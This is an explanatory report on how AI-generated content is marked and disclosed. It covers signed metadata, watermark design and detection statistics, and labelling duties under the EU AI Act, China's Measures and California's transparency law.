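# AI transparency disclosures for human and machine readers

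## Two kinds of reader and the path from a hidden mark to a person

An AI transparency disclosure is information attached to a text, image, sound or video indicating that an AI system made or altered it. Some disclosures are meant for people to see or hear, such as a caption under a video, a small logo in the corner of a picture, or a spoken notice before a recording. Others are data that only software can detect. The EU, China and California all now require some form of marking, and the EU requires companies that build generative AI to mark its output in a form machines can read. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had put an invisible mark into more than ten billion images and video frames.

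*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the US and the EU and finds it unclear whether "disclosure" includes marks that people can't see. If disclosing means telling the public, a mark that takes a secret key to detect doesn't count. The paper uses a broader sense that includes such marks. This sense is more useful because it leaves open whether a hidden mark ever tells the public anything.

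"Machine-readable" has a firmer meaning, at least in US federal law. Section 3502 of Title 44, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), applies the word to data in a format that a computer can easily process "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". The *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that Congress wrote this definition for government data and later extended it to company filings. A scanned page of accounts is a computer file, but a person or a recognition program still has to work out which figure is net profit. If that figure is tagged as net profit, a program can extract it without guessing. A tag that kept the number but dropped the currency would still fail the definition, even if a computer could process it easily, because some of the meaning would be lost.

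### One photograph, three disclosures

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded railway station and gets a convincing image of a flood that never happened. The image file could carry signed metadata, a watermark and a visible label.

Metadata is information about an image file, stored in the file alongside the picture. Ordinary photographs have some, such as the camera model and the date, and anyone with free software can rewrite it. A cryptographic signature makes such changes detectable. The main standard for this is *Content Credentials*, a specification from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the signed metadata is publicly known by the same name. Under the specification, the software that makes the image first writes a list of statements about it, called assertions, such as which tool made it and what edits followed.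 It then computes hashes, short numbers derived from the file's bytes that change if the bytes do, and adds them to the list, which ties the statements to this picture. It gathers the list into a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the signer. The whole package, called the manifest, goes into the image file. Later, a checking program can test the signature against the signer's certificate and recompute the hashes. If someone has altered the statements or the pixels, the check fails.

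People need a checking program, or a website that runs one, to read a manifest. Manifests are also easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), re-encoding and most upload paths remove the manifest too. This loss is called stripping, whether or not anyone intended it, and Gowal and colleagues note that it often happens by accident. A checking program can't distinguish the stripped picture of the flooded station from an old holiday photograph that never had a manifest, so a missing manifest proves nothing. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that changing this would require everything, including real photographs, to carry provenance data, and sites across the web to preserve it.

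A valid signature on an intact manifest shows who vouched for its statements. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, stresses that the signature does not show that the content is true. Sources also define "authenticity" differently. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) separates provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which concerns matters such as whether the picture truthfully represents real events. The C2PA specification uses "authenticity" for facts about a file that a program can verify as untampered. By the C2PA definition, the fake flood is authentic, and so is a signed camera photograph of a staged scene.

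A watermark sits in the pixels themselves. SynthID, the Google system, works with a pair of neural networks: an encoder *f*, which takes an image *x* and returns a very slightly altered copy, and a decoder *g*, which answers +1 for "marked" and −1 for "not marked". Gowal and colleagues write the training problem as

minimise E[ ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1) ], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

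Here τ is a random everyday alteration, such as compression or cropping, ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, and *d* measures how different two images look. The first term grows when the decoder misses a mark after such an alteration, and the second grows when it detects a mark in an unmarked image. The constraint limits how much the encoder may change the image. Raising ε makes the mark sturdier but easier to see, and most of the engineering consists of managing that trade-off. To test whether the mark was invisible, the Google team put original and marked images side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

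Susser and colleagues describe watermarks and signatures as functional opposites, because a signature should break when someone alters the document, while an AI watermark should survive the alteration. Young and colleagues cite attacks that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture, but watermarks are trained to survive common accidental changes such as resizing and compression. OpenAI says it adds SynthID watermarks to its images alongside C2PA metadata partly because the watermarks can survive screenshots. The metadata can hold far more detail than a watermark, which may have room for little beyond an identifier. The C2PA specification lets the two work together, with the watermark holding a reference that software uses to look up a lost manifest in an online store.

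Reading a watermark takes a detector, a tool that reads the mark and reports whether content came from a given AI system. Programs that guess from an image's general look whether AI made it are different and generally less reliable. Whoever runs the watermark also decides whether the detector is available to staff only, a few trusted partners, or everyone. The detector's result is statistical, so it can be wrong. Gowal and colleagues set each detector in their benchmark to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked images, or a thousand in every million. A watermark therefore fits the US definition of machine-readable a little awkwardly. A computer can read one without human help, but it gets a score to compare with a threshold, whereas a manifest gives it a plain statement.

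A visible label is simple: the image generator writes "AI-generated" across a corner of the flooded station, and anyone who looks there and reads English has the information. Cropping removes the label, and so does any editing tool that can fill in the missing patch, which Young and colleagues consider within reach of novices. Forging a label is just as easy, since anyone can paste the same words onto a photograph of a real flood. A social media platform can also display a label next to a picture, but that label is part of the platform's page and is lost when somebody saves the image and sends it to a friend.

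Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and checked each one for marks. Nine had only hidden marks, including the ChatGPT image, which had both C2PA metadata and SynthID. Six had both hidden and visible marks, and the two from Luma had only a visible one, as far as the available detectors could tell. The image of the flooded station would therefore most likely reach its first viewer with two hidden disclosures and look like any other photograph.

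### From the file to the person

For the hidden marks to do that viewer any good, five things have to happen in order. The generator marks the image (call this M). The mark survives until it reaches wherever the viewer is (S). Some software there looks for the mark and reads it (R). An interface displays the result (D). The viewer notices (N). The probability that the viewer learns anything is

P = P(M) × P(S | M) × P(R | M, S) × P(D | M, S, R) × P(N | M, S, R, D)

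where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the success rate among only those images that got through all the earlier steps. Written this way, the formula is exact and doesn't assume that the steps are independent of one another. It does demand some care with evidence. An experiment that puts a label in front of people and counts how many notice it measures only the last factor, and a high score there is compatible with a chain that almost never delivers a label at all.

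All the numbers in this worked example are invented. The second column shows a label that the generator burns into the picture, so people can see it without software or an interface.

| Step | Hidden mark | Burned-in label |
|---|---|---|
| Generator adds it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It survives | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Software reads it | 0.8 | not needed |
| Interface shows it | 0.7 | not needed |
| Person notices | 0.5 | 0.5 |
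| **All steps** | **about 0.15** | **0.36** |

No single step in the hidden column has a very low rate, but about 85 viewers in 100 still learn nothing. With these numbers, even an indestructible watermark would raise survival from 0.6 to 1 and the total to about 0.25, still short of the label. The reading and showing steps together let through only 0.56 of what reaches them, and they depend on platforms' choices, which better watermarking can't change.

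The example favors the visible label by assuming that companies add both kinds of mark equally often. Fábrega and colleagues suggest that providers may think disclosures discourage people from using their tools, and a visible label presumably discourages them more than a hidden mark. In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 15 of the 17 files had a hidden mark and only 8 had a visible one. Putting those shares (0.88 and 0.47) in the top row and changing nothing else gives totals of roughly 0.15 for the hidden mark and 0.19 for the visible label, which greatly reduces the visible label's lead. These totals are not estimates, because 17 files are a small sample and counting each tool once ignores how many people use it.

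The formula also leaves out real pictures that end up with an AI label, though it counts AI pictures whose viewers never find out that they are AI-made. Susser and colleagues report that Meta changed its labelling policy after users complained that authentic photographs retouched with AI tools carried the same label as wholly generated ones.

A suspicious viewer can check an image herself with a public detector, such as the one OpenAI runs for files that its own tools have processed. She then doesn't need a platform to read and show the mark, but she has to be suspicious in the first place and know which company's detector to try.

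### Readers who never pass it on

Hidden marks also have readers that don't show them to anyone. A search engine might use them to filter results, or an AI company might use them to keep generated pictures out of its training data. For these readers the chain ends after the third step, and the invented numbers give 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43.

Susser and colleagues base their case for watermarks on this kind of reader. They compare watermarking to testing wastewater for disease, which lets health officials measure infection in a town without finding out who is ill. Missed marks do much less harm when estimating a total than when judging one picture. If a researcher knows that her detector catches 43% of AI images and it flags 4.3% of a platform's pictures, then about 10% of them are AI-generated (ignoring false alarms). She cannot tell which of the unflagged pictures are AI-generated,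 but she doesn't need to. Her estimate does depend on the 43%, which is uncertain because marking rates differ between companies and some generators add no mark at all. She also needs a fair sample of what is on the platform, which Susser and colleagues concede is hard for outsiders to get. They expect the approach to work best where the platform's owner wants the answer.

Company accounts show the same pattern, though no AI is involved. US companies attach standard tags to the figures in their filings, and the SEC's filing system uses some of those tags to check automatically, in many cases, whether a company has calculated its filing fee correctly. Investors don't see these checks. The SEC notes that they don't need to use the tags, because they can read the same documents in the ordinary way. The tags supplement something people can already read, whereas the nine files with no visible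 mark had no readable disclosure for the hidden mark to supplement.

### Four questions

The chain suggests asking about uptake, survival and use for any machine-readable disclosure, whether it concerns a photograph, a set of accounts or a website's privacy policy. Uptake is about who has adopted the format and how often they apply it. Survival is about whether the information outlasts copying, conversion and upload. Use is about who reads it and whether anything reaches the people it concerns. These three cover the five factors, plus the readers who work in bulk.

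The formula leaves out the fourth question, verification, which is who checks that the information is true. A disclosure can pass all five steps and still show the viewer a false statement, because a forger inserted it or because the company that wrote the disclosure was careless or lying. Signatures help against forgery, but they don't show whether the signer's statement is true. Somebody has to check that by comparing the machine-readable version with the thing it describes.

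## The EU AI Act: one duty for machines, another for people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, divides disclosure duties between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. If a newspaper asks ChatGPT for the picture of the flooded station and prints it, OpenAI is the provider and must put a machine-readable mark in the file, while the newspaper is the deployer and must put a visible label on the picture.

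Much of what follows depends on how one reads the article. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the official reading in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national regulators to use them as their main reference.

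### What each paragraph requires

Paragraph 1 requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Paragraph 3 requires deployers to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or categorizing them by their faces or voices. Neither paragraph has much to do with files that are passed from one place to another.

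Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, though the Act makes allowance for cost and the limits of current technology. The duty applies whether or not the output could fool anyone, so even a poem or a cartoon dragon needs a mark. It doesn't apply to standard editing such as spell-checking or colour correction, to systems that don't substantially alter the user's material, or to police uses authorised by law. The Commission treats translation as standard editing, but a summary or a paraphrase needs a mark. It also excludes source code, single words and captions, and output that only other machines will process. Providers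 must also offer a means of detecting the marks.

Paragraph 4 requires deployers to visibly label two kinds of content. The first is deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. The image of the flooded station therefore counts even if there is no such station, and whether or not the newspaper meant to deceive. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count. For deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure may be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

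The other kind is text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as an AI-written summary of a town council's decision. The deployer doesn't have to label this text if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says the review must include fact-checking, so a spell-check is not enough. Still, a newspaper with ordinary editorial practices can publish a great deal of AI-written text without telling its readers.

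Paragraph 5 requires that the information "referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4" reach the people concerned clearly and distinguishably, at the latest when they first interact with the system or encounter the content. Its reference to all four paragraphs, including the one about machine-readable marks, has caused a dispute discussed below.

### Who owes the viewer no label

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. According to the Commission, a private individual who generates a deep fake and spreads it on social media therefore has no duty to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts is acting professionally and must label them. The provider must add a machine-readable mark to the file in either case. For example, the Commission says a deep fake on a personal Christmas card needs this mark but no visible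 label.

Private users are not the only people outside paragraph 4. The table follows the flooded station through several hands.

| Who is involved | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper generates the picture for a news report | Yes | Yes, from the newspaper |
| A freelance illustrator generates it for her own business | Yes | Yes, from the illustrator |
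| A private person generates it and posts it for fun | Yes | No |
| A broadcaster shows the private person's picture | Yes, from when it was made | No, though media law may require one |
| A social media platform hosts it | Yes, from when it was made | No |
| A newspaper generates a cartoon of a flood instead | Yes | No, because it isn't a deep fake |

Platforms fall outside these duties because they only pass on what others have made. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to do either. The third row is the most worrying because it covers an ordinary person who shares a realistic fake with a large audience, and a hidden mark may be the only disclosure.

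Paragraph 2 makes providers responsible for adding the mark and, through the word "robust", partly responsible for its survival. It also requires them to supply software that can read the mark. It does not require anyone to run that software on a picture in a social media feed or to show the viewer the result.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, might fill this gap. It requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce the systemic risks that their services create, and it lists prominent markings on realistic fakes among the measures they can take. These measures can cover fakes made without AI, whether or not the uploader is a professional. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined the EU database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. By late April 2026, it held about 153 million entries under "synthetic media", of which about 130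 million recorded removals and 1.4 million recorded labels. The entries don't show how often platforms label content without recording it there, so they are weak evidence about labelling as a whole. Still, they suggest that it would be unwise to rely on this law to get every private fake labelled.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the technical duty

Article 50 does not specify a technology. The details are in a voluntary code that six independent experts drafted between September 2025 and June 2026, with comments from more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The code itself, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, has one section for providers and another for deployers. It uses "will" only for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged"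 and "may" for the rest. Several of the measures that would help an ordinary viewer are only "encouraged".

The main commitment is that providers will mark most content twice. Images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF must carry both signed metadata and a watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements, so a sturdier watermark complements the metadata. Providers can also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but cannot rely on these alone.

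Signatories must also preserve existing metadata, as far as feasible, when a user uploads a marked image to their system, and must forbid tampering with it in their terms of use. Signatories that also run a social media platform are only encouraged to preserve metadata there, although much of the stripping happens on such platforms.

Plain text is hard to mark because it has nowhere to keep metadata once someone copies it out of a chat window. The Code therefore accepts a watermark as the only layer of marking, and calls for one only in text longer than 200 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words.

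The reason for a minimum length is statistical. In one common design, the generator secretly sorts the possible next tokens into two halves at each step and leans slightly towards one half. A detector that knows the sorting counts how many tokens *g*, out of *n*, came from the favoured half. In unmarked text it expects *n*/2, give or take √*n*/2, so it computes the score

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

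Suppose, as an invented example, that a watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 60%. A typical marked passage of *n* tokens then scores 0.2√*n*, or about 6.3 for 1,000 tokens, 2.8 for 200 and 1.4 for 50. Unmarked text reaches 2.8 by chance about once in 400 passages, and 1.4 about once in twelve. A teacher who checked 400 honest essays of 200 tokens and treated a score of 2.8 as proof would accuse one innocent student on average, and she would still miss about half of the marked essays of that length. Detection quickly becomes less reliable below 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the length threshold to fall as methods improve.

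So under the Code, a fabricated 100-word eyewitness account of the flood needs no machine-readable mark. If a private person posts it, it needs no visible label either.

### Detectors and the people who may use them

Signatories must offer a free detector for every marking technique they use. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its detector is expensive to run, but never journalists, researchers or regulators. If the general public may come across the content, they must have access to the detector. The detector must report whether it relied on metadata, a watermark or something else. Signatories must delete uploads as soon as the check is over, except for minimal data needed for security. If a provider retires a detector, its replacement must recognise the old marks.

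Text is again the exception, because its watermarks are harder to detect with certainty. Until better methods arrive, a signatory may restrict its text detector to verified experts such as fact-checkers, researchers and authorities. This is a reasonable precaution given the arithmetic above. But an ordinary reader of a long AI-written post by a private person may have neither a label nor a detector, and would then depend on someone else to read the watermark and tell her.

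For images, she still has to know which company's detector to try. Watermarks, unlike signed metadata, have no common standard, and the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a standard interface that lets one tool send a query to the right company's detector. They can put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, so that nobody has to run them all. A group of companies can also run a shared detector that any other signatory may join. Signatories may also use an equivalent solution.

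Some of this is happening as one company, Google, spreads its technology. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on Google's transparency tools. If most large generators end up using SynthID, it will mostly be clear which detector to try. A small provider with its own watermark would still need some way to join in.

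### When a mark counts as effective

The Act requires marking solutions to be "effective". In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues consider a solution effective when people can access the detection result and understand what it means. They say that no quantitative metric goes with this definition and call for an assessment based on users instead. Providers may run panel studies to find out whether people understand the results, but they don't have to.

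This definition rightly considers whether people understand the detector's answer. A score of "0.83" doesn't help someone who can't interpret it, however accurate it is, and a purely technical test would miss that. But the definition covers only people who have already gone to the detector, and the measure doesn't take into account how many people do. If one viewer in ten thousand checks the flooded station and understands the answer, the solution is effective in the Code's sense, even though the other 9,999 still think there was a flood.

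The other requirements are more technical, but the Code sets no thresholds for meeting them, such as a maximum error rate. For reliability, signatories must measure error rates and show that they are low on content of varied length and subject. For robustness, they must test whether marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. They must also test deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto something it doesn't belong to, which a forger could do to make a genuine photograph of a flood look AI-generated. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers first test against their own internal benchmarks, and regulators then review the results.

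### The visible label and the EU icon

The Code turns paragraph 4 into design rules for deployers. Unless a national language law prevents it, the label's main element must be the English abbreviation "AI" in capital letters, even for French readers, who might expect "IA". The Commission's AI Office has designed a free icon in three versions: one with the word "generated", one with "modified", and a basic one with room for the deployer's own text. Deployers may instead use an equivalent label of their own.

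The label has to be recognisable at once, without a click. Deployers should normally embed it in the content, or overlay it so that it appears to be part of the content. A video needs the label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late and cut clips from it. Audio needs a short spoken notice. Bontcheva and colleagues report that user tests in several member states found all the candidate icons easy to notice, and that versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The Code gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

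The only part of these rules that reaches private users is optional. The Code encourages providers to build in a button that lets users add a visible label when they generate the output. This would be useful to a private user who wants to be open about her picture, but someone who wants strangers to believe in the flood won't use it. The viewer sees a label only if the provider builds the button and the user presses it, and neither is required to.

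### Does paragraph 2 also demand a sign that people can see?

All this assumes that a provider's duty ends with hidden marks and a detector. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) instead read paragraph 2 as imposing a dual duty on providers, to mark output in a form that humans can understand as well as in one that machines can read. If they are right, the gap for private users largely closes, because every realistic picture would have a visible mark when it left the generator. Hidden marks alone, which Rijsbosch and colleagues found in nine of seventeen test files, would not be enough.

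Schmitt and colleagues think such a duty is very hard to meet. Their main example is synthetic data, which companies generate to train other AI systems. If thousands of training pictures carry a visible mark, the new system may learn the mark instead of what the pictures show. The researchers suggest keeping two versions of a dataset, one for people and one for machines, but this costs money and adds complexity.

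The text of paragraph 2 gives little support to the reading that it requires visible signs. It requires a machine-readable format and detectability, and doesn't mention visible signs. The best textual argument for that reading is paragraph 5, which requires that the information in paragraphs 1 to 4 reach people clearly at first exposure. If the legislators had meant paragraph 2 to concern only machines, they could have written "paragraphs 1, 3 and 4". A hidden watermark gives a person no information when she first sees a picture, so on a plain reading something more seems necessary.

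Paragraph 4 counts against the dual reading. If providers already had to put a visible label on everything, the separate duty on deployers to label deep fakes would add little beyond a duty not to remove that label. The exceptions would seem stranger still. A newspaper need not label AI-drafted text that an editor has checked, but under the dual reading the provider would have had to label that text before the editor saw it, so the exception would amount to permission to delete the label. It would be odd for a law to limit visible disclosure carefully in paragraph 4 after requiring it almost without limit in paragraph 2.

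The Commission's guidelines limit the marking duty to machine-readable marks and treat visible labels as optional for providers. The Commission also accepts that paragraph 5 applies to paragraph 2, and it reconciles the two by interpreting the "information" in paragraph 5 as the detector's result. That result must be clear to humans and is due at "first exposure", which the Commission here takes to mean the moment when a person opens the detector to check an item.

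This reading gives every word of paragraph 5 an effect, but it badly strains the meaning of "first exposure." A person is ordinarily first exposed to a picture when she sees it. On the Commission's account, someone who sees a fake flood picture and believes it without checking has not yet had her first exposure, and may never have it. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission describes first exposure for content under both paragraph 2 and paragraph 4 as any moment when a person is reasonably likely to meet the output and perceive the disclosure. It adds that information isn't clear if people can easily miss it under normal conditions, for instance because it sits behind layers of menus. A detector on another website is harder to find than most menus. The Commission also says deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark because such marks are not immediately clear to the people who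 see the content.

The Commission's conclusion seems right, but its explanation is weak. The article's structure, especially the exceptions in paragraph 4, makes it unlikely that the article requires a universal visible sign. Sekwenz also describes the article as requiring machine-readable marking from providers and disclosure from deployers. But the phrase "paragraphs 1 to 4" counts strongly against this reading, and a court that gave it more weight could require something in between, such as a notice that appears by default wherever software can read the mark. The Act doesn't say who would have to display the notice.

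If the Commission is right, training pictures need no visible sign, which eases much of the synthetic-data problem. The guidelines also exempt output that passes only between machines and never reaches people. A new system might still learn the hidden watermark, a risk Schmitt and colleagues also raise.

### Dates, signatories and enforcement

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with paragraph 2. The delay covered only marking and detection, so an older chatbot that also makes pictures still had to tell people from August that it was AI. Nobody has to mark pictures or label deep fakes from before August. However, the label rule does apply to text that a deployer generated in July and published in September.

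The guidelines were still only a draft less than two weeks before the duties began. The European Commission approved that draft in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, and it would become applicable on formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

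About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the Code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The total is of limited use because it combines providers with deployers, organisations sign only the sections that apply to them, and it doesn't reflect how much content each signatory's system produces. For paragraph 2, knowing that these six companies signed is more useful than knowing the total, because they run some of the most widely used generators.

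Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to deal with regulators. The European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have assessed the Code as adequate, so regulators will mostly check whether signatories keep to it. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies. The Commission expects such a company to compare its own measures with the Code's, point by point, and warns that it may face more requests for information. Regulators may also count adherence to the Code in a company's favour when they set a fine. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance.

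National market surveillance authorities, which also regulate product safety, enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it, so one regulator oversees how ChatGPT and its closest rivals mark their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; for small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies.

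Anyone may complain to these authorities, including a viewer fooled by a picture of a flood that never happened. On the Commission's reading, her complaint should fail if a private user made the picture and the file carried a proper watermark. Such a dispute could also bring the meaning of "first exposure" before the Court of Justice.

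## China and California: hidden and visible disclosure in the same law

When a private person in the EU posts the picture of the flooded station, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to look for the hidden mark or tell viewers about it. China and California require the platform that shows the picture to do this. They differ on whether the picture must already have a visible label when it reaches the platform. China's rules call a visible label "explicit" and a machine-readable mark "implicit". California's law originally called them "manifest" and "latent".

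### What Chinese generators must add

Four Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, announced the labelling Measures on 14 March 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The standard is mandatory, which in China gives it nearly the force of law, as the newsletter Geopolitechs explains in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

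The Measures take their test for visible labels from the Cyberspace Administration of China's earlier *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 17 of the Provisions covers services whose output could confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic virtual scenes, and other services that generate or significantly change content. The EU's deep fake rule also depends on whether content could mislead, but it puts the duty on the professional who uses the generator, while China puts it on the company that runs the generator. A private user in China therefore gets a labelled picture without doing anything.

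The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), translated in the AGORA database of AI laws, sets rules for each medium. Text needs a notice at its beginning, middle or end, or beside it on the screen. Audio needs a spoken notice or a recognisable rhythm. Video needs a notice on its opening screen or around the player, and may have more later. If the service lets users download or export the result, the file itself must contain the visible label.

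The company must also put a machine-readable mark in the file's metadata. The mark must include "attribute information" (what kind of content it is), the company's name or code, and a reference number for the item. The Measures only encourage watermarks, whereas the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to using both metadata and watermarks for most content. The Measures don't require a cryptographic signature, so someone can forge the mark.

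### What Chinese platforms must do with an upload

Platforms that carry users' posts must check the metadata of uploads and put a notice around each post, with wording that depends on the evidence.

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares that AI made it | It may be AI-generated |
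| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform must also write the attribute information, its own name or code, and a reference number into the file's metadata. This is useful because a clip that has lost its mark gets a new one at the first platform where the uploader declares it as AI-generated or the software detects that it is. The next platform can then read the new mark, provided the file keeps its metadata when somebody downloads it.

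The ranking of the evidence is odd, though. An uploader knows whether she used AI, yet her declaration gets a weaker notice than a line of unsigned metadata. The platform can't check her word, but it can't really check the metadata either. A prankster who copied the right fields into a genuine flood video would get the most confident of the three notices. The Measures forbid people to maliciously fabricate, alter, hide or delete labels, or to supply tools for doing so. This lets the authorities punish forgery but doesn't help a platform recognise it.

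Users who post AI-generated content must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function, which the platform must provide and remind them about. There is no equivalent here to the EU's exemption for private, non-professional use. When app stores review an app, they must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials.

### Asking for a copy without the label

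Article 9 of the Measures lets a user ask for output without the visible label, and the user doesn't have to give a reason. The company may refuse, but if it agrees, it must first make clear in its service agreement that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

The exception applies only to the visible label. The article on metadata has no such exception, so the unlabelled copy should still contain the hidden mark, and a platform that reads it should still display a notice. A film-maker can therefore edit footage with no caption across it, and viewers learn that it is AI-generated when she posts the finished film. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can request an unlabelled copy too, but she also has to remove the metadata, and the company keeps a record of her request for six months.

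### Who enforces the Chinese rules

The Measures contain no fines and leave violations to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities, who act under other laws. Companies must hand over materials about their labelling when they register their algorithms or undergo a safety assessment, so regulators can inspect these materials without waiting for a complaint.

The public gets much less, since the Measures don't require platforms to publish how many posts receive each notice or how often their software finds metadata. The audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review don't fill this gap, because they covered Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and similar services rather than the platforms people use inside China. Outsiders can therefore describe the Chinese system in detail without knowing how well it works, and the legal requirement to show a notice doesn't show that viewers reliably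 see it.

### How California dropped the visible label

California began with both kinds of disclosure. Its 2024 act, SB 942, applied to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users that were publicly accessible in the state. As the text in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) shows, providers had to put a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file, offer a free detection tool, and give users the option of adding a visible label. The legislature had planned to start in January 2026, but a second act, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026. (The announcement from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), is a day early.)

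The visible option was law for 59 days, until an amending act, SB 1000, deleted it with immediate effect on 30 September 2026. The act also deleted the million-user threshold, according to the bill text reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters (2026). Summaries from before October 2026 are out of date on both points.

The law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, which would include a student who builds an image generator and puts it on an open website. It still does not cover text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) points out that an exemption for television, streaming, films and games now covers only games without user-generated content.

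The hidden mark must record the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Since SB 1000 it must also record whether the system created or altered the content. This should help with retouched photographs like those Meta once labelled as if AI had made the whole picture. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and compatible with widely recognised industry standards. These requirements apply "to the extent it is technically feasible", which gives providers considerable leeway when a mark turns out to be fragile.

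Eight kinds of edit, including cropping, sharpening, colour changes and noise removal, count as "minor modifications" and need no mark. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), a campaign group, raised this as a concern. Cropping seems the most doubtful exemption, since cutting the dry half out of a photograph can make a puddle look like a flood.

Each provider must also offer a free "disclosure verification tool", formerly called the detection tool. People can upload a file or paste a link, and other software can call the tool directly. A provider may send people to someone else's tool if that tool can read the provider's marks, which makes the duty much cheaper for the student to meet. The tool must not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed.

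A user who downloads a model can often switch off its marking. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 bars websites that host such models from knowingly offering one that doesn't add the marks. Under SB 1000, a provider who learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to cut the licensee off or send a warning. A licensee who gets a warning has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee fails to do so, the provider must tell California's Attorney General. The provider has no duty to look for licensees who have disabled the marks.

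The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation per day, a full year would cost $1,825,000. That could ruin the student, but a company the size of Google could treat it as a small running cost. It is also far below the €15 million that the EU can impose.

### What California platforms owe from January 2027

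The Act's duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027. They apply to social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million unique monthly users. A messaging service counts as "mass" only if it lets someone send content to more than 100 people at once.

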